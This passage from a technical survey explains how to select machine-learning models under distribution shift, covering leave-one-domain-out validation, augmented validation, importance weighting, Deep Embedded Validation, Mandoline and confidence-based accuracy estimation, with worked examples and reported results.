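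When a model trains on both sources, colour is no longer a reliable cue, so the model has to use shape. ERM reached 72.7% accuracy on this target with pooled validation, close to the 75% limit for shape, and 46.0% with leave-one-domain-out validation. When the 10% domain was the target, both methods gave 10.0%, because colour worked well in both sources and neither method could detect that colour would fail on the target.

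The selection method can also determine which algorithm appears better. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain. On Colored MNIST, it scored 51.8% with pooled validation, no better than ERM, but with oracle selection it scored 70.2% to ERM's 58.5%. A researcher who tuned IRM with target labels and ERM without them would credit IRM with a gain that came mostly from the labels. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm incomplete without a selection method and hold its inventors responsible for specifying one. They also ask researchers to label oracle results clearly and limit access to the target. They limited their own oracle selection to 20 final checkpoints per search, which may be why it did slightly worse than pooled validation on Office-Home.

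With any one selection method, no algorithm beat ERM's average by more than a point. Later work found that better selection would also have added little on larger collections. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on three domains of DomainNet or NICO++ (photographs of objects in six surroundings) and tested them on the other three. The average gap between selection on source data and oracle selection ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. Part of that gap is probably due to luck, as in the brain-scan study.

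### A separate domain for validation

A developer can permanently reserve one or more source domains for validation instead of rotating through them. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) chose hyperparameters and checkpoints this way in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. Each candidate needs only one training run, and the validation score is for the same model that the developer will use, so the developer can also compare seeds and checkpoints. However, the model never trains on the reserved domains. The method also assumes that the shift from the training domains to the validation domains resembles the shift to the target.

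In Camelyon17, the collection of tumour images, three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation set and a fifth the target data. Koh and colleagues trained four algorithms with ten seeds each. One algorithm, Group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst source domain. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Algorithm | Held-out images, training hospitals | Validation hospital | Target hospital |
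|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% (5.2) | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% (5.2) | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4% (3.6) | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |

The algorithms rank in the opposite order on the validation and target hospitals, apart from a tie at the top, but the differences on the validation hospital are small. CORAL leads ERM there by 1.3 points with a standard error of about 1.1, so the lead could easily be chance. On the target, CORAL trails ERM by 10.8 points with a standard error of about 3.2, and the validation results gave almost no indication of this gap.

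The validation hospital was also a poor guide for choosing among random seeds. With fixed hyperparameters, ERM's accuracy varied about twice as much across seeds on the target hospital as on the validation hospital, partly because early stopping had selected the checkpoint from each run that did best on the validation hospital. Koh and colleagues conclude that some models do well at every hospital but that nobody can reliably identify them from the training and validation data.

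Koh and colleagues found that selecting models on images from a fourth hospital gave better results on the target hospital than selecting them on held-out images from the training hospitals. This was a hard test of the method, because they chose the hospital whose images looked most distinctive as the target.

### Altering the source examples

A developer with only one source domain has no second domain to hold out, but can alter the validation images instead. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) uses all 76 image alterations in a public software library, which sorts them into ten groups by type. The method makes ten altered copies of each validation image, using one random alteration from each group, and chooses the candidate with the highest accuracy on the resulting set. This assumes that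 such a broad collection will include some alterations that resemble the real shift.

Many training methods also use altered images, which would make the validation shift familiar to the model. Efthymiadis and colleagues avoid this by training on half of the groups and validating on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. After choosing a setting, they train the final model with all ten groups. Without splitting the groups, the validation score was too high for methods that had trained on the same alterations, and for ACVC, an existing method whose own training includes some of them.

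Tests of the approach covered seven combinations of dataset and network, with more than 4,500 trained models. Using it to choose between training methods and tune the learning rate gave target accuracy 15.4% higher, in relative terms, than ordinary source validation (for example, about 69% instead of 60%). The selected models reached over 98% of the oracle's accuracy on average. Tuning a single hyperparameter gave smaller gains of 1.0 point for the learning rate and 2.3 points for the weight of a loss term that encourages the use of shape.

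The largest gains came when the candidates differed greatly in how they handled changes of style. In one test, Efthymiadis and colleagues trained six methods on photographs from PACS and tested them on its paintings, cartoons and sketches. Source accuracy had a weak negative correlation with target accuracy, and augmented validation selected a model that was 22.2 points more accurate than the one selected by source accuracy. Augmented validation most often selected the researchers' own method, which trains on edge maps as well as images. Many of the alterations change texture or colour but leave shape intact, as a change from photographs to sketches does, so they imitated the shift to these targets well.

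Altering source data would work less well for a shift that no standard alteration imitates. In the earlier shape-and-colour example, recolouring images would expose the model that relies on colour, but if the misleading cue were the background, most alterations would leave it in place.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to weaken a misleading cue without knowing what it is. The method first trains a network to extract features that, together with the class label, predict which source domain an image came from. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label differs between domains, so the network has to extract colour. For each validation image, the method then finds the image of another class with the most similar extracted features and adds it to the validation set. A red image labelled 1 is matched with a red image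 labelled 0, so colour becomes much less useful for predicting the label.

On the Colored MNIST domain where colour reverses, this balanced validation raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 30.7% without changing training. On the other two domains it changed accuracy by less than half a point. The 30.7% is close to the 30.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained for ERM with oracle selection, so the remaining problem is the candidate models, which still do worse than guessing. IRM's accuracy rose from 10.2% to 40.1%. When Li and colleagues balanced the training data as well, ERM reached 69.7%.

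The method requires the cue's correlation with the label to differ between source domains. If colour matched the label equally often in every source domain, it would not help to predict the domain, so training would not lead the network to extract it.

### Penalizing differences between domains

Some selection scores combine source accuracy with a penalty for treating the source domains differently. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, select the model with the lowest value of

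(1 − α) × classification loss + α × domain discrepancy,

with both terms measured on source validation data and α = 0.2. The discrepancy is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the model's features have the same distribution in every domain. A model that maps every image to the same features would have no discrepancy and no use, so the classification loss gets the larger weight. Lyu and colleagues also consider only models between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss for each hyperparameter setting. This excludes the models with the very lowest loss, which ordinary source validation would favour.

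They justify the score with a theorem about the smallest discrepancy between source and target that any feature extractor can achieve while keeping source loss below a limit Δ. They prove that this minimum never falls as Δ is lowered. The theorem supports the score only weakly. It allows the minimum to stay constant, in which case there is no trade-off, and it concerns the discrepancy between source and target, whereas the score can measure only discrepancies between sources.

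The experiments compared the score with pooled validation for 12 training algorithms.

| Collection | Algorithms improved | Average, pooled validation | Average, penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Colored MNIST, reversed domain | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% |

On PACS, the score improved more algorithms than it harmed but lowered the average, because three of the losses were between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On Colored MNIST, every algorithm remained far below the 50% expected from guessing. Lyu and colleagues found similar results for α between 0.1 and 0.3, but they have no method for setting α on a new dataset.

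### A rule fixed before its test

A researcher who tries several selection rules on the same benchmarks will probably find one that looks good by chance. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (November 2026), Zaveri guarded against this by developing a rule on two datasets and testing it on two others.

An earlier experiment in the same study scored each hyperparameter setting by the midpoint between its average and worst accuracy on held-out source domains. Compared with pooled validation, this changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to 0.83) and −0.34 points on product reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). It also required three training runs per setting instead of one.

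For the main study, Zaveri generated 64 hyperparameter settings, varying the learning rate, dropout and four other quantities, and used the same 64 for every target. On VLCS and Office-Home, which provide eight targets, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 and used the results to design this rule:

1. Rank the 64 settings by pooled source validation and keep the top 16.
2. For each of these, train models with one source domain left out at a time and score each on the missing domain.
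3. Choose the setting with the highest mean score minus the standard deviation across domains, averaged over three seeds.

For example, a setting that scores 80, 78 and 70 on three held-out domains has a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 4.3, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives 71.7. A setting that scores 75, 75 and 74 gets 74.2, so the rule selects it despite its lower mean.

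Zaveri then fixed the rule before training any model on TerraIncognita, which has four camera locations, or SVIRO, which has computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models. For each of these 14 targets (the four locations and ten car models), Zaveri trained five final models with the setting chosen by the rule and five with the setting chosen by pooled validation, using the same five seeds for both.

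| | Effect of the rule (points) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 (interval −0.685 to +0.960) | 5 | 9 |

The rule did not reliably improve on pooled validation. The interval includes both a gain and a loss of more than half a point, so the study does not show that the two methods are equivalent. In all 14 cases the rule's setting had a better held-out-domain score than the pooled choice, but only five of those settings had higher mean accuracy on the target.

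Results on individual targets varied widely around the average. The rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 on one car. On 11 of the 14 targets, its choice beat the pooled choice with some of the five seeds and lost to it with others. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, so a developer who trained each choice once could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

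Zaveri noticed afterwards that all five wins came from settings that pooled validation had ranked between 2nd and 8th, while all six choices ranked 9th to 16th lost. But in a later comparison over all four datasets, limiting the choice to the top eight settings lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 points. None of the nine alternatives to pooled validation in that comparison met the criteria Zaveri had set for further testing. When Zaveri chose the best rule on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, accuracy fell by an average of 0.43 points.

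The study used one small pretrained network with most layers frozen, and each run lasted only 200 training steps. Balanced accuracy on TerraIncognita was between 20% and 31%. Longer training or a larger network might change the result, but no comparably careful test has yet shown a gain from holding out source domains.

### Why the best ranking can have the wrong leader

The earlier ten-candidate example showed that a high rank correlation does not guarantee a good choice, and Zaveri's eight development targets show the same in practice. The table's last column gives the average selection gap over these targets, relative to the best of the 64 settings.

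| Selection score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.67 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.2 |

On both datasets, the leave-one-domain-out mean had a higher rank correlation than the version with the penalty, but its average selection gap was nearly twice as large.

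With 64 candidates, the order of the top candidates has little effect on the rank correlation. Suppose a score ranks the bottom 48 correctly but reverses the top 16. The squared rank differences add up to 1,360, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 1,360/(64 × 4,095) = 0.97, even though the candidate with the best score is actually the 16th best.

A wide hyperparameter search makes it more likely that a score will have a high rank correlation but still put the best settings in the wrong order. The learning rates in Zaveri's search differed by a factor of up to about 300, so some settings would barely train in 200 steps. Almost any score can separate these settings from the rest, which raises its rank correlation. The best settings are much closer together, so noise in the score or an effect specific to one source domain can decide their order.

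The range of candidates also helps reconcile Zaveri's result with the gains from augmented validation. In Zaveri's development data, pooled validation already came within about a point of the best setting, so no other rule could have gained much. Efthymiadis and colleagues chose between methods that differed far more. With one older network on PACS, plain training reached 43.5% and their best variant reached 61.0%. Ordinary source validation tended to miss that difference because all the methods did well on photographs. Their large gains therefore support using altered images to choose a training method, but are much weaker evidence for using them to tune its settings.

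### When held-out domains resemble the target

Held-out domains are most informative when there are many of them and the target comes from the same population. WILDS includes wildlife photographs from 323 cameras and Python code from 8,421 repositories, both split at random between training and testing, so a new camera is roughly interchangeable with a held-out one. The four image styles in PACS are not a random sample, so good results on held-out paintings and cartoons are weaker evidence of how a model will do on sketches.

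Zaveri's SVIRO results give a rough idea of how many source domains a developer needs. Across the ten cars, the effect of switching from the pooled choice to the rule's choice had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, although this includes seed noise and the pair of settings compared varied between cars. If the difference between two settings varies this much from domain to domain, its average over three source domains has a standard error of 1.7/√3, or about one point. A true average advantage of one point would therefore be hard to detect with three domains, and about 12 would be needed to make it twice the standard error. If the differences are normally distributed, a setting with that advantage would still do worse on about 28% of individual targets.

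The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Pooled validation and a reserved validation domain need one training run per candidate. Augmented validation adds only the time to score ten times as many images. If training also uses the alterations, however, each setting needs two runs. Leave-one-domain-out needs one run per source domain for every setting. Yu and colleagues count 60 training runs for each algorithm and target under DomainBed's standard protocol, with 20 settings and three repeats. With three source domains, leave-one-domain-out would need 180 runs just to score the settings.

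Zaveri's shortlist reduced the extra training that held-out-domain scores require. For the 14 test targets, pooled validation took 2,688 short training runs, and scoring the top 16 settings on held-out domains took another 4,896. Scoring all 64 settings this way would have taken 19,584. If a developer can do extra runs, the evidence is stronger for using them on the ensemble of averaged models that Arpit and colleagues tested.

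## Reweighting source validation data to match the target

A developer with unlabelled target inputs can make source validation data resemble the target by giving some examples more weight than others. If covariate shift is the only difference between the domains, the reweighted score is an unbiased estimate of target accuracy. But the estimate can be very noisy, because a few heavily weighted examples may determine most of it.

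### Importance-weighted validation

Let ℓ(*x*, *y*) be a candidate's loss on an example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The target risk R_T is the expected loss on the target, which is the error rate when the loss is 0 or 1 in this way. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) showed how to estimate R_T from labelled source data. For continuous inputs, the sums below become integrals.

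1. By definition, R_T = Σ p_T(*x*) p_T(*y*|*x*) ℓ(*x*, *y*).
2. Under covariate shift, p_T(*y*|*x*) = p_S(*y*|*x*), so R_T = Σ p_T(*x*) p_S(*y*|*x*) ℓ(*x*, *y*).
3. If p_S(*x*) is positive wherever p_T(*x*) is, we can multiply and divide by p_S(*x*), so R_T = Σ p_S(*x*) p_S(*y*|*x*) *w*(*x*) ℓ(*x*, *y*), where *w*(*x*) = p_T(*x*)/p_S(*x*).

The last expression is the source average of *w*(*x*)ℓ(*x*, *y*), so the developer multiplies each validation example's loss by its weight, averages these weighted losses, and selects the candidate with the lowest average. Step 3 requires the source to cover the target, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The developer must also know *w*, and the candidate must not have been trained on the validation examples.

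Sugiyama and colleagues proved that the same weighting removes the bias from leave-one-out cross-validation, apart from the small effect of training on one fewer example. The proof holds for any loss, model or training method.

In the day-and-night example, 90% of source images but only 20% of target images show daytime scenes. Each day image therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, and each night image gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. With 900 day images and 100 night images in the validation set, the weighted accuracies are

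- model A: (900 × 0.98 × 0.22 + 100 × 0.60 × 8)/1,000 = 67.6%
- model B: (900 × 0.94 × 0.22 + 100 × 0.80 × 8)/1,000 = 82.8%

(using the unrounded weight of 2/9). These are the models' true target accuracies, so weighting puts B first, whereas ordinary source validation selected A.

### How much information is left

The 100 night images now carry 80% of the total weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from a much smaller sample. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

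n_eff = (Σ*w*_i)²/Σ*w*_i².

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of examples. Here it is 1,000²/(900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²), or about 155. Weighting raises the standard error of A's score from 0.7 points to about 3.9. B's lead of 15.2 points is still clear, but a lead of two or three points would not be. A developer would need about 6,400 source images to match the precision of 1,000 labelled target images.

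The effective sample size falls quickly as more features shift. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, considered *d* independent normal features whose means all shift by λ standard deviations. In a large sample, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−*d*λ²) of the number of examples. With λ = 0.5, 10,000 validation examples have an effective sample size of about 7,800 if there is one feature, 820 if there are ten and 67 if there are twenty. Maia Polo and Vicente also proved that adding a feature never raises this fraction in a large sample. Removing features can raise it, but they warn that *p*(*y*|*x*) may then differ between the domains even if it was the same before.

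The formula is only a rough guide. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that its derivation treats the size of a candidate's errors as unrelated to the weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the formula therefore gives the same answer for every quantity being averaged, although the same weighted sample can be good for estimating one quantity and very bad for another. Its value also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite.

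The weights can have infinite variance even if the source covers every target input. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed around zero in both domains but varies less in the source. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reports that the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the source distribution narrows. It becomes infinite once the source's standard deviation is 71% of the target's or less, because inputs far from zero are then too rare in the source relative to their large weights.

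The weighted estimate can also be skewed when the sample is small. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, drew 10,000 validation sets from a source whose standard deviation was 75% of the target's. With the smallest sets, about twice as many estimates were below the target risk as above it, because most sets contained none of the rare, heavily weighted examples. This biased the choice of a regularization setting. The effect had almost disappeared with 32 examples, but the data had only one feature, and they expect more features to require more data.

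One remedy is to limit the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes relative weights, p_T(*x*)/((1 − λ)p_S(*x*) + λp_T(*x*)), which cannot exceed 1/λ. The developer chooses this λ. With λ = 0.1, the night images' weight falls from 8 to 4.7 and the effective sample size rises from 155 to about 209. However, limiting the weights introduces bias, because the weighted data now represent a target with 68% night images instead of 80%. B still ranks first, but the bias could change which model ranks first if their scores were closer.

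### Early tests

Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation on a regression problem with 150 training examples. The source inputs were centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target inputs were centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The candidates were straight lines fitted with different degrees of importance weighting. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean target error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation, 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 with oracle selection. In a large sample, the effective share for this shift is about 7%, so the 150 examples would be equivalent to about ten. Weighting still worked well because the candidates differed greatly in target error.

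The gains were much smaller on real data. In 14 tests on brain signals recorded in different sessions, weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation three times and tied with it 11 times. Each win was by at most 1.3 points, or one or two of the 112 test examples. Sugiyama and colleagues caution that an unbiased estimate does not guarantee good model selection, because the estimate also has variance.

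### Estimating the weights with a classifier

In practice, the developer has to estimate *w*. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a distribution to each domain's inputs and divided one density by the other, but this is hard to do accurately for images or text. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. This requires no task labels. If *M*(*x*) is the classifier's estimated probability that *x* came from the source, and it trained on *n*_S source inputs and *n*_T target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

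*w*(*x*) = (*n*_S/*n*_T) × (1 − *M*(*x*))/*M*(*x*).

In the day-and-night example, a classifier trained on 1,000 images from each domain gets 100 night images from the source and 800 from the target. It should therefore give a night image a probability of 100/900 = 0.11 of being from the source, and the formula gives that image a weight of 8. For a day image, the probability is 900/1,100 = 0.82 and the weight is 0.22.

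The weights depend on the classifier's probabilities, so a classifier that usually guesses the right domain may still give poor weights. When the samples are equally large, an example with *M* = 0.02 has a weight of 49, and one with *M* = 0.01 has a weight of 99. An error of one percentage point can therefore double the influence of an example that already has one of the largest weights.

### Deep Embedded Validation

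*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which estimates the weights from a candidate model's internal features instead of the raw inputs. Many adaptation algorithms train a network to produce features with similar distributions in the source and target domains. Weights based on those features should therefore be less extreme than weights based on the inputs.

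For each candidate, the developer computes features for the source training data, the source validation data and the target inputs. A small classifier learns to tell the source training features from the target features, and its probabilities give a weight *w*_i for each validation example. If the example's loss is ℓ_i and its weighted loss is *L*_i = *w*_iℓ_i, the score is

R_DEV = mean(*L*) + η(mean(*w*) − 1), where η = −Cov(*L*, *w*)/Var(*w*).

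The method selects the candidate with the lowest score. The second term is a control variate, a quantity with a known expected value that helps cancel chance errors in the first term. Correct weights average 1 over the source distribution, so if their average in the validation set is above 1, the set happens to contain too many heavily weighted examples. The term corrects for this, and the size of the correction depends on how closely the weighted losses follow the weights. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the best choice of η multiplies the score's variance by 1 − ρ².

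Suppose the validation set in the day-and-night example happens to contain 120 night images instead of 100. Model A still gets 2% of day images and 40% of night images wrong. Its weighted error is now 38.8%, well above the true 32.4%, and the average weight is 1.156. The formula gives η = −0.411, so the correction is −0.411 × 0.156, or −6.4 points. This brings the estimate back to 32.4%. The correction cannot remove the noise from measuring A's night accuracy on only about 100 images.

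Kaichao You and colleagues tested DEV on VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs, and on Office-31, which has pictures of office objects from three sources. In each test, the candidate models were trained with the same adaptation algorithm but with different learning rates and values of one other setting. The table shows the target accuracy of the selected models.

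| Selection method | VisDA | Office-31, average of six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Weights from fixed pretrained features | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| DEV without the control variate | 70.2% | not tested |
| DEV | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| Oracle selection | 72.6% | 88.2% |

On VisDA, weighting on pretrained features did much worse than no weighting. You et al. attribute this to a large gap between the domains in those features, which made the weights unstable.

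The control variate can itself make the score unstable. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), which includes DEV in a benchmark of a million checkpoints, reports that η can become very large when the weights hardly vary. Suppose a candidate has a 20% error rate, and its estimated weights average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the correlation between errors and weights is just 0.1, the DEV score is about 56%. If the correlation is −0.1, the score is about −16%, which is impossible for an error rate and would make this candidate look like the best.

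Musgrave and colleagues propose dividing the weights by their maximum and then shifting them so that their average is 1. This makes the correction term zero. The score is then the ordinary source loss plus the covariance between the losses and the scaled weights, so it stays closer to source validation.

### When the candidate's features hide the shift

DEV estimates target risk correctly only if the same features imply the same label probabilities in both domains. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that this condition can fail even if covariate shift holds for the inputs. A network usually discards some information, so inputs with different labels can end up with the same features, and the mix of those inputs can differ between domains.

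In their example, each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. The coordinates have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A candidate that keeps only the first coordinate can predict every source label correctly, but then gets every target label wrong. The first coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, so every weight in feature space is 1 and the estimated target error is zero. A candidate that keeps only the second coordinate gets the same estimate, and its true target error is zero.

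Weighting the raw inputs would also fail in that example, because the source does not cover the target. The two methods give different results if the signs instead differ for 99% of source inputs and 1% of target inputs. Weights on the raw inputs are then 99 for source examples with matching signs and about 0.01 for the rest, which gives the correct estimate of the first candidate's target error, 99%. The weights in that candidate's feature space are still all 1, which gives an estimate of 1%. An adaptation algorithm that makes the domains look alike can therefore make DEV's estimate both more stable and less accurate.

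### Weighting on chosen attributes

Mandoline weights examples only on attributes that the developer thinks are relevant. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) motivate this in *MANDOLINE* with an example that has two independent features. The first has a somewhat different normal distribution in each domain. The second has no effect on the candidate's loss, but it always lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. No source input could have come from the target, so weights based on both features are all zero, and so is every candidate's estimated loss. Weighting on the first feature alone gives the right answer. The same problem would arise if a camera printed the date on every source photograph but on no target photograph.

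With Mandoline, the developer writes slicing functions that each answer a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether an image is blurry or whether a sentence contains "not". Mandoline estimates the weights from how often the answers and certain pairs of answers occur in each domain. Because tests such as keyword searches are imperfect, the developer can also specify how often each function is wrong. Half of the source validation data is used to estimate the weights and the other half to score the candidates. If the functions miss a relevant part of the shift, the estimate is biased, and more data will not remove the bias.

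Chen and colleagues measured the average error of the estimated target accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shift | Source accuracy | Classifier weights on all features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face images, from 1% to 30% blurry | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence relations, from SNLI to MNLI | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The researchers created the first two shifts by changing how often labelled attributes appeared, and gave Mandoline those attributes. The shift from SNLI to MNLI is a more realistic test, because nobody had a complete list of the differences. For that shift, the slicing functions used each candidate model's own outputs (its predicted class and uncertainty), as DEV uses the candidate's features.

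For this shift, Chen and colleagues also ranked eight models by estimated accuracy. The Kendall rank correlation with the true order was 0.786, and the only mistakes were among the top three. With eight models and no ties, that correlation means 3 of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order, so the top three must have been reversed. Mandoline would therefore have selected the third-best model, but the three were within about a point of each other.

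The choice of attributes can greatly affect the error. In another test, the target contained sentence pairs that share most of their words, and 1% of these pairs were added to the source. A single slicing function for shared words gave an average error of 16.9 points. Adding three more kinds of slicing function reduced it to 5.9, and adding the ordinary classifier weights as another slice reduced it to 0.6. A developer without target labels could not have measured these improvements.

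### Missing inputs and changed labels

If the source contains no night images, reweighting cannot show how the candidates perform at night. A developer can detect this gap from the average weight. If day images make up 20% of the target and all of the source, each should have a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2, and an average of 0.2 instead of 1 means that 80% of the target is missing from the source. Rescaling the weights to average 1 hides the problem, so a developer should check the average first. The effective sample size does not help here, because the day images all have equal weights and 1,000 of them count as 1,000.

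Weighting inputs also fails if *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, and it can make the ranking worse. In the shape-and-colour example, the colour model leads by 10 points on the source but is far worse on the target. The two cues conflict in 26% of source images and 74% of target images, so weighting counts each conflicting image 2.8 times and each of the others 0.35 times. Colour is right in 69% of the source conflicts, so the weighted accuracies are 76.5% for the colour model and 48.1% for the shape model, and the colour model's lead grows from 10 points to 28. The weights are exactly right for the inputs, but the ranking is still wrong because colour is right in only 3% of the target conflicts.

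Under label shift, weighting by label instead of by input can correct the estimate. Sugiyama and colleagues note that their method is still almost unbiased with the weight p_T(*y*)/p_S(*y*). In the pneumonia example, where prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, each patient with pneumonia gets a weight of 50 and each patient without it gets 0.95. The developer must estimate the target's label frequencies without target labels, and have reason to believe that *p*(*x*|*y*) has not changed.

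### When many source labels are missing

Source labels can also be a biased sample of the source. A hospital knows a laboratory result only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, and a bank sees repayments only from applicants it approved. Ulichney and Coston (2026) address this problem together with covariate shift in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, published in June 2026. If *D* is 1 for a labelled source example and 0 for an unlabelled one, and π(*x*) is the probability that a source example with input *x* has a label, then

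R_T = E_S[*w*(*x*) × (*D*/π(*x*)) × ℓ(*x*, *y*)].

With the new factor, each labelled example also represents similar unlabelled examples. Suppose annotators labelled all 900 day images but only a random half of the 100 night images. Each labelled night image then gets a weight of 8/0.5 = 16, and the effective sample size falls from 155 to about 78.

The formula adds two assumptions to those of ordinary importance weighting. Whether an example has a label must depend only on recorded features, and every kind of source example must have some chance of being labelled. The first assumption fails if doctors order tests because of symptoms missing from the records.

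Ulichney and Coston recommend a more stable estimator than the weighted average. A model is first trained on labelled source data to predict the candidate's loss from the input, and its predictions are averaged over the target inputs. This average is then corrected using the weighted prediction errors on labelled source examples. Small errors in the weights and in the predicted losses do less harm because the remaining bias depends on products of the two kinds of error.

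They tested it on intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, so that they knew the true target risk. They trained the candidate model on data from one hospital and used three others with different patients as targets. Their estimator had the least bias at all three. Its typical error was among the lowest, but methods that corrected only one of the two problems sometimes matched it. In further simulations, every estimator became more biased as *p*(*y*|*x*) changed or as unrecorded factors affected which patients had labels.

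These tests measured how well the method estimates one fixed model's risk, not how well it ranks candidate models. Some errors may cancel in ranking because the same weights apply to every candidate, but only if the candidates make similar mistakes on the heavily weighted examples.

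## Estimating target accuracy from unlabelled examples

A developer can estimate each candidate model's target accuracy from its predictions on unlabelled target inputs, then select the candidate with the highest estimate. Two estimation methods, average thresholded confidence and agreement-on-the-line, often come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. That may be too imprecise to choose between similar candidates, and both methods can fail badly when models are confidently wrong.

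### Two targets with the same inputs

Suppose half the patients in the source have a disease, and a blood test is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. In the target, 74% of tests are positive. This could happen in at least two ways:

- Under covariate shift, a positive test still means an 80% chance of disease and a negative one a 20% chance. In that case 64.4% of target patients have the disease.
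- Under label shift, the test is still positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. In that case 90% have the disease, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

A candidate that follows the test is 80% accurate in both targets. A candidate that always predicts disease is 64.4% accurate in the first and 90% in the second, so the better candidate differs between the targets. The source data and the target inputs are identical, so any method that uses only these will give the same estimates for both targets. Its estimate for the candidate that always predicts disease must therefore be wrong for at least one target.

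Garg and colleagues prove in the same way that target accuracy is not identifiable. They consider two targets with the same inputs but different label probabilities for some of those inputs. Wherever the probabilities differ, a classifier predicts whichever of two labels is less likely in the first target than in the second. Its error is then higher in the first target, but the developer cannot tell from unlabelled data which target they have.

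An assumption makes it possible to determine target accuracy if it leaves only one possible p_T(*y*|*x*). Covariate shift does this if every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source, and the developer can then use importance weights. Label shift does this if the classes' input distributions differ enough to work out the new label frequencies. In the example here, 74% of tests are positive, which implies a prevalence of 90%. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists other assumptions behind published estimators, including that the target's label frequencies are known and that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the target.

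The proof applies to arbitrary classifiers, so a method can also work by making assumptions about the candidate models. Average thresholded confidence assumes that a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and agreement-on-the-line assumes that agreement between models changes in the same way as their accuracy.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy in three steps:

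1. Record the model's confidence on each source validation example, usually the probability it gives to its predicted class.
2. Find the threshold below which the share of validation examples equals the model's error rate on them.
3. Count the share of target inputs with confidence above that threshold. This is the estimated target accuracy.

For example, suppose a model gets eight of ten validation examples right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. Its error rate is 20%, so two examples must fall below the threshold, which could be 0.65. These need not be the two the model got wrong, because the method matches only the number of errors. If the confidences on ten target inputs are 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.75, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51, six are above 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

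Two older methods give higher estimates for the same data. The first uses the model's average confidence on the target as the estimate, which gives 71.6%. The second, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from source accuracy, which gives 80 − (82.3 − 71.6) = 69.3%.

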